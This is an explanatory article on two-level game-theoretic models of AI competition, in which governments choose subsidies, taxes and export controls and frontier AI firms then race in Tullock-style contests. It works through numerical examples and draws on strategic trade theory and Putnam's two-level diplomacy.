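# Two-level models of AI competition: firms racing inside a rivalry between states

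## Who plays at each level, and what each can choose

A two-level model of AI competition is a game in which governments first choose policies and firms in several countries then compete under them. Economists have used such models since the 1980s to study subsidies and tariffs in industries with a few large firms, aircraft being the usual example. AI fits this pattern because a few companies compete for the lead while their home governments fund them, restrict them or cut off their rivals' supplies. Few published models of AI competition include both levels in full. Most describe only a race between firms or only a race between countries, so their policy conclusions can fail once the missing players respond.

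### Developers, chip makers and states

Developers are the firms that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. In the model, each developer wants the prize, V, which is the value of winning the race to the winning firm. It chooses its race effort, the resources it spends to get ahead, and X is the total race effort across all firms in all countries. It also chooses how much performance or money to give up to make its systems safe, a sacrifice researchers call the safety tax.

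Chip makers such as Nvidia sell the main ingredient of compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models). They choose prices, volumes and customers, and they earn more when developers anywhere spend more. A modeler can give chip makers their own move, between those of the governments and the developers, or represent their behavior only through the price each developer pays for compute. Using only the price is simpler and loses little unless the question concerns the chip makers' own profits or research.

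A state, in these models, is a government with one ranking of outcomes and one decision. The home state is the government whose choice the modeler is examining, and the foreign state is its rival. A state counts the profits of its own firms. It may add a security premium, B, which is the extra value of having the winner at home beyond the firm's prize. It must also account for the disaster loss, the expected harm from an AI catastrophe, which all countries bear whoever causes it. The state chooses policy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organization RAND, point to the export controls and investment restrictions of successive US administrations, which both promoted domestic innovation and kept critical inputs from competitors. China and the European Union have launched similar initiatives.

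### The order of moves and how to solve the game

Game theory studies situations in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. If the only dangers are falling rocks and cobras, the fugitive can rank the bridges by risk. If an armed pursuer is also waiting on the far bank, the safest bridge becomes the most likely place for an ambush, and the fugitive can no longer rank the bridges without guessing what the pursuer expects.

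A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, at which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. It may be an outcome that nobody likes. When players move in sequence, modelers find the equilibrium by backward induction. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define this as finding the best last move for whoever makes it, then working back in time with the later moves taken as given. In a two-level model the firms move last, so the modeler first finds the equilibrium among the firms for each combination of government policies. Each government then picks its best policy, given its rival's policy and how the firms would respond. A government therefore cannot count on a response that its firms would find unprofitable.

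*Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026), a trade paper that doesn't involve AI, illustrates the firms' choices. Two firms take an import tax and research subsidies as given, and each chooses its output and its research. For the foreign firm, the best amount of cost-cutting research is k = q / ((1 − s)φ), where q is its output, φ measures how steeply research costs rise, and s is the share of those costs that a subsidy covers. If s rises from zero to one half, the firm does twice as much cost-cutting research at the same output. The import tax discourages research that improves quality, because the firm keeps only part of the extra revenue. Each firm's output depends on the other's, so a policy aimed at one firm affects both.

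The order of moves in a model is an assumption about who can commit to a choice. If developers expect their government to drop a safety rule as soon as a foreign rival pulls ahead, they will act on that expectation now, and a model in which the government moves once and stands by its choice will give misleading results.

The simplest model of the race itself is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which a firm's chance of winning is its own effort divided by total effort. If a developer spends 30 and its rivals together spend 70, it wins with probability 0.3, and its expected payoff is 0.3V − 30, where V is the value of winning. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) describes a more general version in which effort x produces output a·x^r, and a firm's chance of winning is its share of total output. Here a is the firm's efficiency and r governs how strongly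 output responds to effort. When r is 1 and all firms are equally efficient, the chance of winning is again a firm's share of total effort. Some versions have no equilibrium in which every player settles on a single level of effort, and the choice of r can determine whether one exists.

Tullock's formula comes from the study of rent-seeking, where parties spend money to win favors from government. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) shows when innovation contests and patent races have the same strategic structure as rent-seeking contests. The plain formula assumes that someone always wins. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) adds a minimum standard of performance, so the prize may go unclaimed, with a probability that shrinks as total effort grows. This variant is more complicated but may better fit a technology whose arrival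 is uncertain.

### Putnam's two-level game

Political scientists use nearly the same name for something else. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a national leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with domestic legislators, agencies and interest groups. Negotiators reach a tentative deal at Level I, and each side's constituents ratify or reject it at Level II, either by formal vote or by withholding the cooperation it requires. A side's win-set is the set of deals its constituents would accept, and an agreement is possible only where the two win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it also strengthens the negotiator's bargaining position, because the negotiator can argue that people at home would never agree.

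Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national product, Japan to pursue 7 percent growth, and the United States to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it through alone.

Putnam's domestic groups can accept or reject a deal, but the firms in a nested model of AI competition have no vote. They respond to policy by spending more or less, and they compete directly with firms abroad. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow AI development could fail in two ways. The US Senate might refuse to ratify it, which Putnam would call involuntary defection, a leader's inability to deliver on a promise made in good faith. Or both countries might ratify it, and developers outside the agreement might then speed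 up. Putnam offered the two tables as a metaphor and expected such games to be hard to solve mathematically.

### Models in which only states play

Abraham and colleagues model a race between two countries, with no firms, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B, which here does not mean the security premium. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

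Accelerating against a cautious rival is then worthwhile if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, values chosen here for illustration, the left side is 16.

| One country's expected payoff | Rival at baseline, c = 10 | Rival accelerates, c = 10 | Rival at baseline, c = 20 | Rival accelerates, c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at baseline | 60 | 34 | 60 | 24 |
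| It accelerates | 66 | 50 | 56 | 40 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both accelerate, so each country's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. In either case, accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because one accelerating country is enough to impose c on everybody and holding back does not reduce it. This is a strong assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the risk might instead rise when both countries accelerate.

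They also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in a given round and the baseline pace brings better returns in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also written for RAND, again takes the United States and China as the two players. It starts from a single-round game in which mutual cooperation gives the highest growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. In later versions, powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes all worsen the outcome, while shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

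Abraham and colleagues do not explain how a country accelerates. They explicitly set aside the tactics of firms and assume that countries guide them. They name private firms among the players to include in a fuller model.

### A model in which only firms play

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh leave out governments and ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow AI research to a safe pace. Each firm picks a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

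Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual risk. When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing (advancing together in step with safety) is not. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. The two cutoffs differ because the firms are rivals, so a firm that slows down recovers something only if the other slows down too.

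With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case at 0.9 in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that will race regardless. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races, even though two evenly matched firms would both do better by pacing together. Restraint is harder still if firms hold new models internally before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. For a middle range of risks, pacing survives only when that delay is short.

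### When a country can count as one player

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The algebra would carry over, but the payoffs would need to be reconsidered. The firms in their model lose only profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier for players who also cared about losses to society. A government presumably cares about some of those losses, but it may also value the lead for its own sake. If that adds 1 to both α and β in the example, the lower cutoff stays at 0.5 because it depends on the difference between them, while the upper cutoff rises from 1 to 1.5. At an effective hazard of 1.2, all-out racing would then be an equilibrium between the two governments but not between two firms. This is an inference from the published formulas, and it leaves out the losses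 to society, which would make pacing easier.

Speed is harder to translate between firms and countries. A country's capability is roughly that of its best developer, so if two American firms are level and one pauses, the American frontier keeps advancing at full speed. The country pauses only when every developer near the frontier does.

A model that merges the home firms into a single national player will also tend to understate how hard they race. Suppose two home firms and one foreign firm each spend 10, which gives each a one-in-three chance of winning under the contest formula. If one home firm doubles its spending to 20, its own chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but the home country's combined chance rises only from 2/3 to 3/4, because half of the firm's gain comes from the other home firm. The firm counts its whole gain when deciding how much to spend, while a single national player would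 count only the half taken from the foreign firm.

It is therefore reasonable to treat a country as one player if it has a single serious developer, or if its government can set the pace for all its developers. The United States in 2026 meets neither condition, though government pressure could move it some way toward the second. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme for calming the race between developers. Its list of open problems includes the risk that state pressure or direct financing might lead American labs to ignore the scheme, especially if the government offered a shield from liability in return for coordination, and the risk that national AI programs could bypass it altogether. Models without governments leave out these risks.

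Putnam would also object to the upper level. He argued that central decision-makers disagree on nearly all important issues and that "the state" should take a plural verb. Modelers who give each government a single objective in a two-level model set that objection aside so that the model can be solved.

### A map of resources instead of a game

*AI Sovereignty* (June 2026), by Clancy of the University of Maryland and Naugle of Sandia National Laboratories, links individual server cabinets to national computing power. It uses a causal-loop diagram, which charts which quantities push others up or down, and does not solve for anyone's best choice. Its smallest unit is the AI cabinet, a housing for servers. Cabinets fill data centers, and data centers add up to a nation's total computing power. By the paper's figures, a cabinet with 32 Nvidia H100 chips delivers about 128 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS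 is a quadrillion calculations a second), so about 7,800 cabinets would provide one zettaFLOPS, the unit the paper uses for national computing power.

In the diagram, shortages of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers limit growth. A nation can relieve its own shortages or worsen an adversary's, and Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's attack on two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 as an example of the latter. The diagram is good for identifying where bottlenecks might occur. But it includes no profit-seeking firms that make decisions, so a government cannot use it to judge whether a subsidy would raise total investment or replace money that developers would have spent anyway.

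### What governments can do

The policy instruments that a two-level model can compare include:

- subsidies for home developers, or support for a national champion, a single domestic firm that the state favors or creates by merger;
- public data centers, compute credits and other measures that change the price of compute;
- safety regulation and risk levies, which are government charges on dangerous development;
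- market-access conditions, rules that a product must meet before anyone may sell it in a country, wherever its maker is based;
- border measures, charges or restrictions on imports that are meant to offset weaker rules abroad;
- export controls on chips and on the equipment for making them;
- common rules, limits that bind every developer in the race equally.

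## A race between two countries solved from the firms up

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries competing to build superintelligence and leaves to future work what it calls the nested games among actors within each nation. A small example with firms inside each country shows what those games can change. The example uses round numbers to illustrate, not to estimate any real race, and its policy results follow from its assumptions.

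### The race without policy

Two identical countries have m firms each. A firm wins the prize V with probability equal to its share of total effort X, and each unit of effort costs it c. When a firm adds a little effort, its expected prize rises at the rate V × (its rivals' effort) / X². The firm keeps adding until this gain equals c. With 2m identical firms, a firm's rivals supply the fraction (2m − 1)/2m of all effort, so the condition becomes V(2m − 1)/(2mX) = c, which gives

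X = V(2m − 1)/(2mc).

The formula is standard. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* gives the matching expression for one contestant among n, (n − 1)V/(n²c), and shows that the equilibrium is unique under these assumptions.

If V = 100, c = 1 and m = 2, each of the four firms spends 18.75, so X is 75. Each wins with probability one quarter, so its expected prize money is 25 and its expected profit is 6.25. With one firm in each country, X would be 50. As the number of firms grows, X approaches 100, the full value of the prize.

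### How foreign firms respond

If a firm's rivals exert a total effort of Y, its own best effort is √(VY/c) − Y. This rises with Y as long as the firm exerts more effort than all its rivals combined, and falls once they exert more than it does. In the example, each firm's rivals together exert three times its effort, so if the home firms together add one unit, a foreign firm cuts back because its own effort now brings a smaller return.

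A foreign firm that was the only one to respond would cut its effort by a third of a unit. But the two foreign firms also respond to each other, and when one cuts back the other has less reason to. If each ends up cutting by δ, then δ = ⅓(1 − δ), so δ is a quarter, and together they cut half a unit. For any m, a firm responding alone would cut by (m − 1)/(2m − 1), and the same reasoning gives

δ = [(m − 1)/(2m − 1)] × [1 − (m − 1)δ], so δ = (m − 1)/m².

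Multiplying by the m foreign firms, foreign effort changes by −(1 − 1/m) for each extra unit of home effort.

The response works the same way in reverse. When home effort falls by one unit, foreign effort rises by the leakage rate, 1 − 1/m, so total effort falls by only 1/m. The leakage rate is zero with one firm in each country, 1/2 with two, and 3/4 with four. It does not depend on V or c. Leakage occurs even if no firm moves a laboratory abroad, because home restraint makes the race more worthwhile for foreign firms.

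### Two motives that cancel

Each state sets k, the cost per unit of effort that its own firms face. A tax puts k above the true cost c, and a subsidy puts it below. Both states choose at the same time, and then the firms compete. Tax revenue and subsidy payments stay inside the country, so they cancel out of the national payoff, which is the expected value of a home win minus the true cost of home effort.

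If the state values a home win exactly as the winning firm does, so that the security premium B is zero, it has two opposing reasons to interfere. When a home firm adds effort in the four-firm example, its expected prize money rises at a rate of 1 per unit, which just covers the cost. But a third of that gain comes from the other home firm, so the country gains only 0.67 per unit. A state that took foreign effort as fixed would therefore tax its firms to limit how much they compete for each other's expected winnings.

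But foreign effort isn't fixed. The foreign firms cut their effort by half a unit, which is worth another 0.33 to the home country. The full gain is therefore 1, equal to the cost, so the state's best policy is to do nothing. The same holds for every m. With foreign effort fixed, the country gains V/(2X) per unit of home effort. The foreign cutback adds (1 − 1/m) times that amount. The sum, V(2m − 1)/(2mX), equals the firm's own gain from a unit of effort, which it already takes into account.

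*The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Battles for Monopoly* (1992) examines this tension in research contests where the winner takes an export market. It finds a strategic incentive to subsidize research, and a corrective incentive to tax it whenever a country has more than one firm in the contest. It concludes that a subsidy is likely to be attractive only if there are few domestic firms. In the illustration the two incentives balance because both countries have the same number of firms, so the larger retreat that comes with more foreign firms offsets the crowding that comes with more home firms.

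### Adding a security premium

A state that cares about winning for its own sake values a home win at W = V + B. Its gain from home effort is then W/V times the gain its firms count, so it lowers their cost in proportion:

k = Vc/W.

With B = 100, W is 200 and each state pays half its firms' costs. The firms race as hard as they would for a prize of 200 without the subsidy, so X doubles to 150, but the odds stay even. Each country's payoff falls from 62.5 without policy (half of 200, minus 37.5 of effort) to 25 (half of 200, minus 75). Each firm still earns 6.25, because competition leads the firms to spend the entire subsidy of 37.5 per country on extra effort.

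| Payoffs (home, foreign) | Foreign state does nothing | Foreign state pays half |
|---|---|---|
| Home state does nothing | 62.5, 62.5 | 0, 100 |
| Home state pays half | 100, 0 | 25, 25 |

A state that subsidizes alone does very well. Its two firms spend 50 each, and the foreign firms drop out because even their first unit of effort would bring in no more than it cost. Paying half is each state's best reply whatever the other does. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues found between two countries, but their model assumed the payoffs, while here they come from the firms' choices.

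The size of the loss depends on the share-of-effort formula, which always produces a winner and so counts all extra effort as waste. Two states acting together would therefore want the firms to compete with almost no effort. If faster progress also benefited users, each country would lose less than 37.5 from a matched pair of subsidies, and both might even end up better off.

### Adding a disaster loss

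Suppose each unit of total effort, wherever it occurs, also costs each state d in expected disaster loss, and that firms ignore this. (In a model of frontier laboratories, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the name hazard externality to the part of the risk that a laboratory adds but does not bear.) An extra unit of home effort raises total effort by only 1/m after the foreign firms respond. The home state therefore treats c + d/m as the cost of that unit, and it chooses

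k = (V/W)(c + d/m).

With V = B = 100, c = 1 and d = 2, the policy depends on how many firms each country has.

| Firms per country (m) | Leakage rate | Disaster cost per unit of home effort (d/m) | Chosen unit cost (k) | Policy | X without policy | X with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 50% tax | 50 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | none | 75 | 75 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% subsidy | 87.5 | 116.7 |

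The danger per unit of effort and the premium on winning are the same in every row, but a state reduces risk less by restraining its own firms when each country has more of them. With one firm in each country, a unit of home restraint lowers world effort by a full unit. With four, foreign firms offset three quarters of that reduction, so the home country gives up much of its chance of winning for a small cut in risk. The state taxes its firms if m, the number of firms in each country, is below dV/(cB), which is 2 here, and subsidizes them if m is above it. As m grows, the disaster term in the formula shrinks toward zero, and a state that fully understands the danger chooses nearly the same subsidy as one that ignores it.

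In the middle row, both countries would do better if both states taxed their firms than if they left them alone. At X = 75, each country expects a disaster loss of 150, and its payoff is −87.5. If both states doubled their firms' costs, X would fall to 37.5 and each payoff would rise to 6.25. Neither state does this alone, because neither gains from taxing while the other does nothing.

### What depends on symmetry

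The exact cancellation at B = 0 depends on the countries being identical. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, studied contestants that can commit to a level of effort before their rivals choose theirs. In a contest between two unequal players, the favorite commits to more effort than it would choose in a simultaneous contest, and the underdog commits to less. With many players, any one of them commits to more effort as long as no rival is more likely than not to win.

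A state can make such a commitment on its firms' behalf through a tax or subsidy. Suppose each country has one firm. If the home firm is ahead, extra effort from it discourages the foreign firm, so the home state should subsidize it. If the home firm is behind, extra effort from it provokes the foreign firm to spend more, so the home state should tax it. Neither reason applies when the firms are evenly matched. Possajennikov (2008), in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests*, proved for a broad class of formulas that includes this one that a contestant gains nothing by committing against one equal rival, however far the committed effort is from the equilibrium. With more than two equal contestants, a contestant does gain by committing. A state with two firms would therefore want to subsidize either one if it considered that firm alone, and it refrains only because part of that firm's gain would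 come from its other firm.

Unequal numbers of firms also upset the balance. A country with one firm facing four equally efficient foreign firms should subsidize even when B is zero, because it has no crowding at home and its subsidy makes the foreign firms retreat a lot. The country with four firms should tax.

The leakage rate also changes when the race is uneven. If there are n foreign firms with a combined share q of total effort, the rate is (n − 2q)/(1 + n − 2q), which doesn't depend on the number of home firms. With two foreign firms, the rate is 0.6 when they hold a quarter of total effort and one third when they hold three quarters. With a single foreign firm, it can be negative. If that firm accounts for 60 percent of total effort, it cuts its own effort by a quarter of a unit for each unit the home side cuts, because a leader can ease off when its challenger weakens.

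All of this assumes that foreign firms can see the policy. Morgan and Várdy's *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (2005) shows that moving first has no value if observing the first mover's effort has any cost. The second mover never chooses to observe, because in equilibrium it can work out what the first mover did. In the illustration, this suggests that a secret subsidy can't be justified as a way to deter foreign firms. With two firms each and no premium, states whose policies were hidden from foreign firms would tax by 50 percent, since only the crowding motive would remain. Morgan and Várdy also found that moving first keeps its full value when the second mover can observe how effective the first mover's effort was, as a long jumper sees a rival's distance. This holds only if the cost of observation is small enough, and a published law or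 a released model is easier to observe than a classified budget.

### What depends on the formula

*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) gives a reasonable justification for the share-of-effort formula. Effort gives a firm independent draws from a common pool of possible results, and the best draw wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the best, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of the draws. Research that consists of many separate attempts at the same problem might fit this description. Kirkegaard also shows that Dixit's two-player results hold across a wide family of noisy contests, provided the contestants use the same kind of technology. The results can fail when technologies differ, for instance when one developer pursues riskier ideas than another.

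Corchón sets out the properties that the formula imposes. One is that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged. Another is that removing one contestant leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, which Corchón considers debatable. In his counterexample, the first and second teams in a three-team league are equally likely to finish on top, yet the first would always beat the second if the third did not play. The formula would also fail for a developer that does well mainly against one particular rival.

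The formula also determines in advance how a lead affects the firm behind. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, show that in every Tullock-type contest, extra effort by the leader makes the follower's effort less effective at the margin, which they call suppression. Their own formula also allows the reverse, empowerment, which they expect where patents are weak and knowledge spreads through imitation, reverse engineering and people changing jobs. AI knowledge can spread in all three ways. If these effects are strong enough, a subsidy to a leading home developer would encourage the foreign follower, and Dixit's advice to the favorite would reverse.

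The case for intervention also depends on the kind of research. Staiger and Bagwell (1990), in *The Sensitivity of Strategic and Corrective R&D Policy in Oligopolistic Industries*, considered research that makes a firm's costs more or less variable without changing their average. The strategic case for intervention then disappears, and the corrective motive becomes a reason to subsidize when there are several domestic firms. In the battles for monopoly described earlier, the strategic motive remains even for this kind of research.

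Constant costs may be the least realistic assumption in the illustration, because a developer that wants to double its effort quickly has to bid for scarce chips, power and staff. If a firm's costs rose with the square of its effort, the leakage rate would be (m − 1)/(3m − 1). With two firms in each country, that is one fifth, compared with one half under constant costs, and it stays below one third however many firms there are. Foreign firms would still expand when home firms held back, but by much less, so regulating at home would do more good.

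### Firms as members of a national team

Economists also study contests between groups. Whether the firms of one country behave like a team depends on who gets the prize. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) sets out a general model in which the winning group divides its prize partly in equal shares and partly in proportion to effort. With purely proportional division, a member's expected payoff is the same as a firm's in the illustration. With equal division, each member can benefit from the others' effort without contributing. If the winning country's two firms split the 100 equally, total effort would drop from 75 to 25.

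*Entry and disclosure in group contests* (2025) describes this free-riding as a fundamental difference between group contests and individual ones. It can be so extreme that a single player in each group makes all the effort, as in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025), where all members of a group share the outcome. National security is a shared prize of this kind, so it makes sense that firms left to themselves don't race for it.

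The economist Mancur Olson argued that free-riding makes large groups worse than small ones at pursuing their interests. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, showed that the larger group is instead more likely to win if the cost of effort grows at least as fast as the square of effort, even if its members must divide the prize among themselves. Every laboratory study of group size in Sheremeta's review also found that larger groups won more often, including cases where theory predicted the reverse.

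The same experiments are a reason to distrust the exact numbers in models like this one. Across 30 experiments on contests between individuals, the median overspending relative to the equilibrium was 72 percent, and some group contests produced up to five times the predicted effort. The subjects were playing for modest sums in laboratories, and a company with a board and a finance department may be more careful. But in most of the studies, when the experimenters changed the rules, the results moved in the predicted direction.

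## Why a state might subsidize its own firms

In the contest between two identical countries, a state with no security premium gained nothing by subsidizing its firms. The best-known economic argument for subsidies comes from product markets. James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in 1985 that a country can gain by subsidizing an exporter, because the firm takes sales from a foreign rival and its profit can rise by more than the subsidy costs. Economists call this rent shifting, the use of policy to move profit from foreign firms to home firms.

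### The argument and its premises

Spencer and Brander (2008), in *Strategic Trade Policy*, restate the model. One home firm and one foreign firm make the same product, and barriers such as high fixed costs keep other firms out. Both therefore earn more than a normal return, so there is profit to shift. They sell everything in a third country, so neither government has domestic consumers to consider. The home state first announces a subsidy that it cannot withdraw. The two firms then choose their outputs at the same time (Cournot competition), and the price adjusts to clear the market.

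Suppose the price is a − Q, where Q is total output, each unit costs c to make, and the gap a − c is 12. If the home firm sells x and the foreign firm sells y, each unit earns 12 − x − y above its cost. The foreign firm's best output is (12 − x)/2, so it retreats by half a unit for every unit the home firm adds. With a subsidy of s per unit, the home firm's best output is (12 + s − y)/2. Solving the two together gives

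x = (12 + 2s)/3 and y = (12 − s)/3.

The home country's payoff, its firm's profit minus the subsidy, is x(12 − s)/3. The payoff is highest at s = 3, where the firm makes a profit of 36. Taxpayers provided 18 of that, so the country keeps 18, compared with 16 without the subsidy.

If both states subsidize, the best home subsidy against a foreign subsidy of s* is (12 − s*)/4, and each state settles on 2.4.

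| | Home output | Foreign output | Profit per unit before subsidy | Home payoff | Foreign payoff | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Home subsidy of 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 40.5 |
| Both subsidize at 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 | 46.08 |

Both exporting countries lose from the matched subsidies, but neither wants to stop alone, so they have a reason to sign a trade agreement that bans such subsidies. Buyers would lose from the agreement. The subsidies increase buyers' gain (the most they would have paid, minus what they did pay) by more than the exporting countries lose, because two firms with market power produce too little without subsidies.

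The home firm could not get the same result by announcing that it will sell 6. If the foreign firm ignored the announcement and kept selling 4, the home firm would earn 12 by selling 6 and 16 by selling 4. The subsidy makes the larger output more profitable, so the foreign firm believes that the home firm will sell 6.

The case for a subsidy is stronger when the home firm's costs are low. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander 1995) gives the best subsidy for unequal costs as a/4 − c/2 + c*/4, where c is the home firm's unit cost and c* is the foreign firm's. If the home firm's cost rises by 2 in the example, the best subsidy drops from 3 to 2. A struggling firm is therefore a poor candidate, although Spencer and Brander warn that politics may direct the money to declining industries anyway.

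### Taxes, shareholders and promises

The calculation treats a dollar of subsidy and a dollar of profit as equal. But taxes discourage work and investment, and Brander cites estimates that raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy $1.17 to $1.56. In the example, the first dollar of subsidy increases the home firm's profit by $1.33, so a subsidy isn't worthwhile if that dollar costs more than $1.33 to raise. Even at $1.17, the best subsidy falls from 3 to about 1, and the country's gain falls from 2 to about 0.3.

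Foreign shareholders weaken the case for a subsidy in the same way, since a government has little reason to count their share of the profits. If foreigners own more than a quarter of the home firm, residents receive less than a dollar from the first dollar of subsidy.

The subsidy also works only if the foreign firm expects the state to pay it. Once the foreign firm has cut its output to 3, the home country would do better to cancel the subsidy and let its firm sell 4.5, which would earn 20.25. A foreign firm that expects this will not cut its output. Firms may also move before the government does. Brander describes work by Carmichael, prompted by testimony that American exporters set their prices before the Export-Import Bank decides how much to subsidize the buyer. In Carmichael's model, firms raise their prices in anticipation of the subsidy, and the government, trying to restore sales,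 covers the increase dollar for dollar. In this model, the country would lose nothing by abolishing the program.

### When a tax works better

*Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) showed that the case for a subsidy can turn into a case for a tax if firms compete by setting prices. Suppose buyers want eight units in total. They buy four from each firm when the prices are equal, and the cheaper firm takes one unit of sales from the other for every 1 of difference in price. Each firm then charges 4 above cost, sells 4 units and earns 16, as before.

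If the home state now taxes its own firm by 3 per unit, that firm raises its price to 6 above cost. The foreign firm faces a less aggressive rival and raises its own price to 5 above cost. The home country sells only 3 units but earns 18, counting the tax revenue, and the foreign country earns 25. If both states tax, each chooses a tax of 4, prices rise to 8 above cost and each country earns 32. Although two active governments hurt each other when firms compete on quantity, here they help each other at the buyers' expense, because the taxes push prices toward those a cartel would charge.

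In Eaton and Grossman's model, the best policy depends on how the foreign firm's actual response differs from the one the home firm expects. If the home firm's expectation is correct, the state should neither subsidize nor tax it. A government would therefore need to know a good deal about how an industry competes before choosing between a subsidy and a tax. Brander considers the price model no less plausible in general than the quantity model.

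Having several home firms can also reverse the policy. Dixit made this point in 1984, in work that Brander summarizes. The cause is the same crowding as in the contest, since subsidized home firms also take sales from one another. In the quantity example with h home firms and f foreign firms, the best lone subsidy is

s = 6(f + 1 − h) / [h(f + 1)].

The best subsidy is 3 with one firm on each side and 1 with two on each side. It is zero with two home firms and one foreign firm, and becomes a tax of 1 with three home firms and one foreign firm. Crowding no longer cancels the strategic motive when the numbers are equal, as it did in the contest, because foreign firms cut back more when firms compete on quantity.

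### Entry and scarce inputs

If new firms can enter freely until profits fall to a normal return, there are no excess profits for a subsidy to shift from foreign firms to domestic ones. Horstmann and Markusen developed this objection in 1986, arguing that a subsidy can attract too many firms, each operating at an inefficiently small scale.

In the quantity example, entry by a second home firm can turn the gain from a subsidy into a loss. Suppose every firm has a fixed cost of 16, so that with one firm in each country, both just break even. A home subsidy of 3 cuts the foreign firm's earnings to 9, which doesn't cover its fixed cost, so it leaves. If no other firm could enter, the home firm would have the market to itself and the country would gain 17.75. But the subsidy also makes it profitable for a second home firm to enter. The two firms then earn 9 each after fixed costs, while taxpayers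 pay 30, so the country loses 12.

Dixit and Grossman raised another difficulty in 1986, which appears only when a government considers more than one industry. As Brander describes their model, a country has several exporting industries, each with one home firm and one foreign firm, and the industries all draw on the same fixed supply of scientists. If each industry needs scientists in fixed proportion to its output, one can grow only if another shrinks.

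Suppose two industries like the one in the quantity example share eight scientists, and each unit of output requires one scientist. If a subsidy moves two scientists to the first industry, it produces 6 units and the country earns 18 there, a gain of 2. The second industry then produces only 2 units, its foreign rival expands to 5, and the country earns 10 there, a loss of 6. Subsidizing both industries equally would not help either, because it would only bid up scientists' wages. Dixit and Grossman found that some of the case for subsidies returns if firms can replace scientists with other workers.

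Experienced AI researchers and advanced chips might be scarce in the same way as the scientists in the trade model. A grant that lets a frontier developer hire a hundred more researchers may take them from domestic companies working on robotics, drug discovery or chip design, which have foreign rivals too. This is an inference from the trade model, and it applies best over a year or two, before universities can train more people and factories can make more chips. It also assumes that the scarce input stays within the country. Brander cites a study by Ulph and Winters in which scientists can move abroad, and research subsidies are attractive because they draw scientists away from other countries. A subsidy that brings in foreign researchers is therefore easier to defend than one that moves researchers between domestic firms.

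### Subsidies for research

Spencer and Brander studied support for research in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (1983), before their paper on exports. In their three-stage model, governments set research subsidies, firms then choose how much cost-cutting research to do, and finally the firms choose their outputs.

Even without a subsidy, the firms do more research than would minimize the cost of what they produce. Each firm does this because lower costs will let it sell more, and its rival, knowing this, will produce less. A government can still have a reason to subsidize research, because each firm takes the other's research as given, while a government that moves first can influence how much research the foreign firm does. The best subsidy per unit of research equals the extra profit the home firm earns from the foreign firm doing less research when home research rises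 by one unit.

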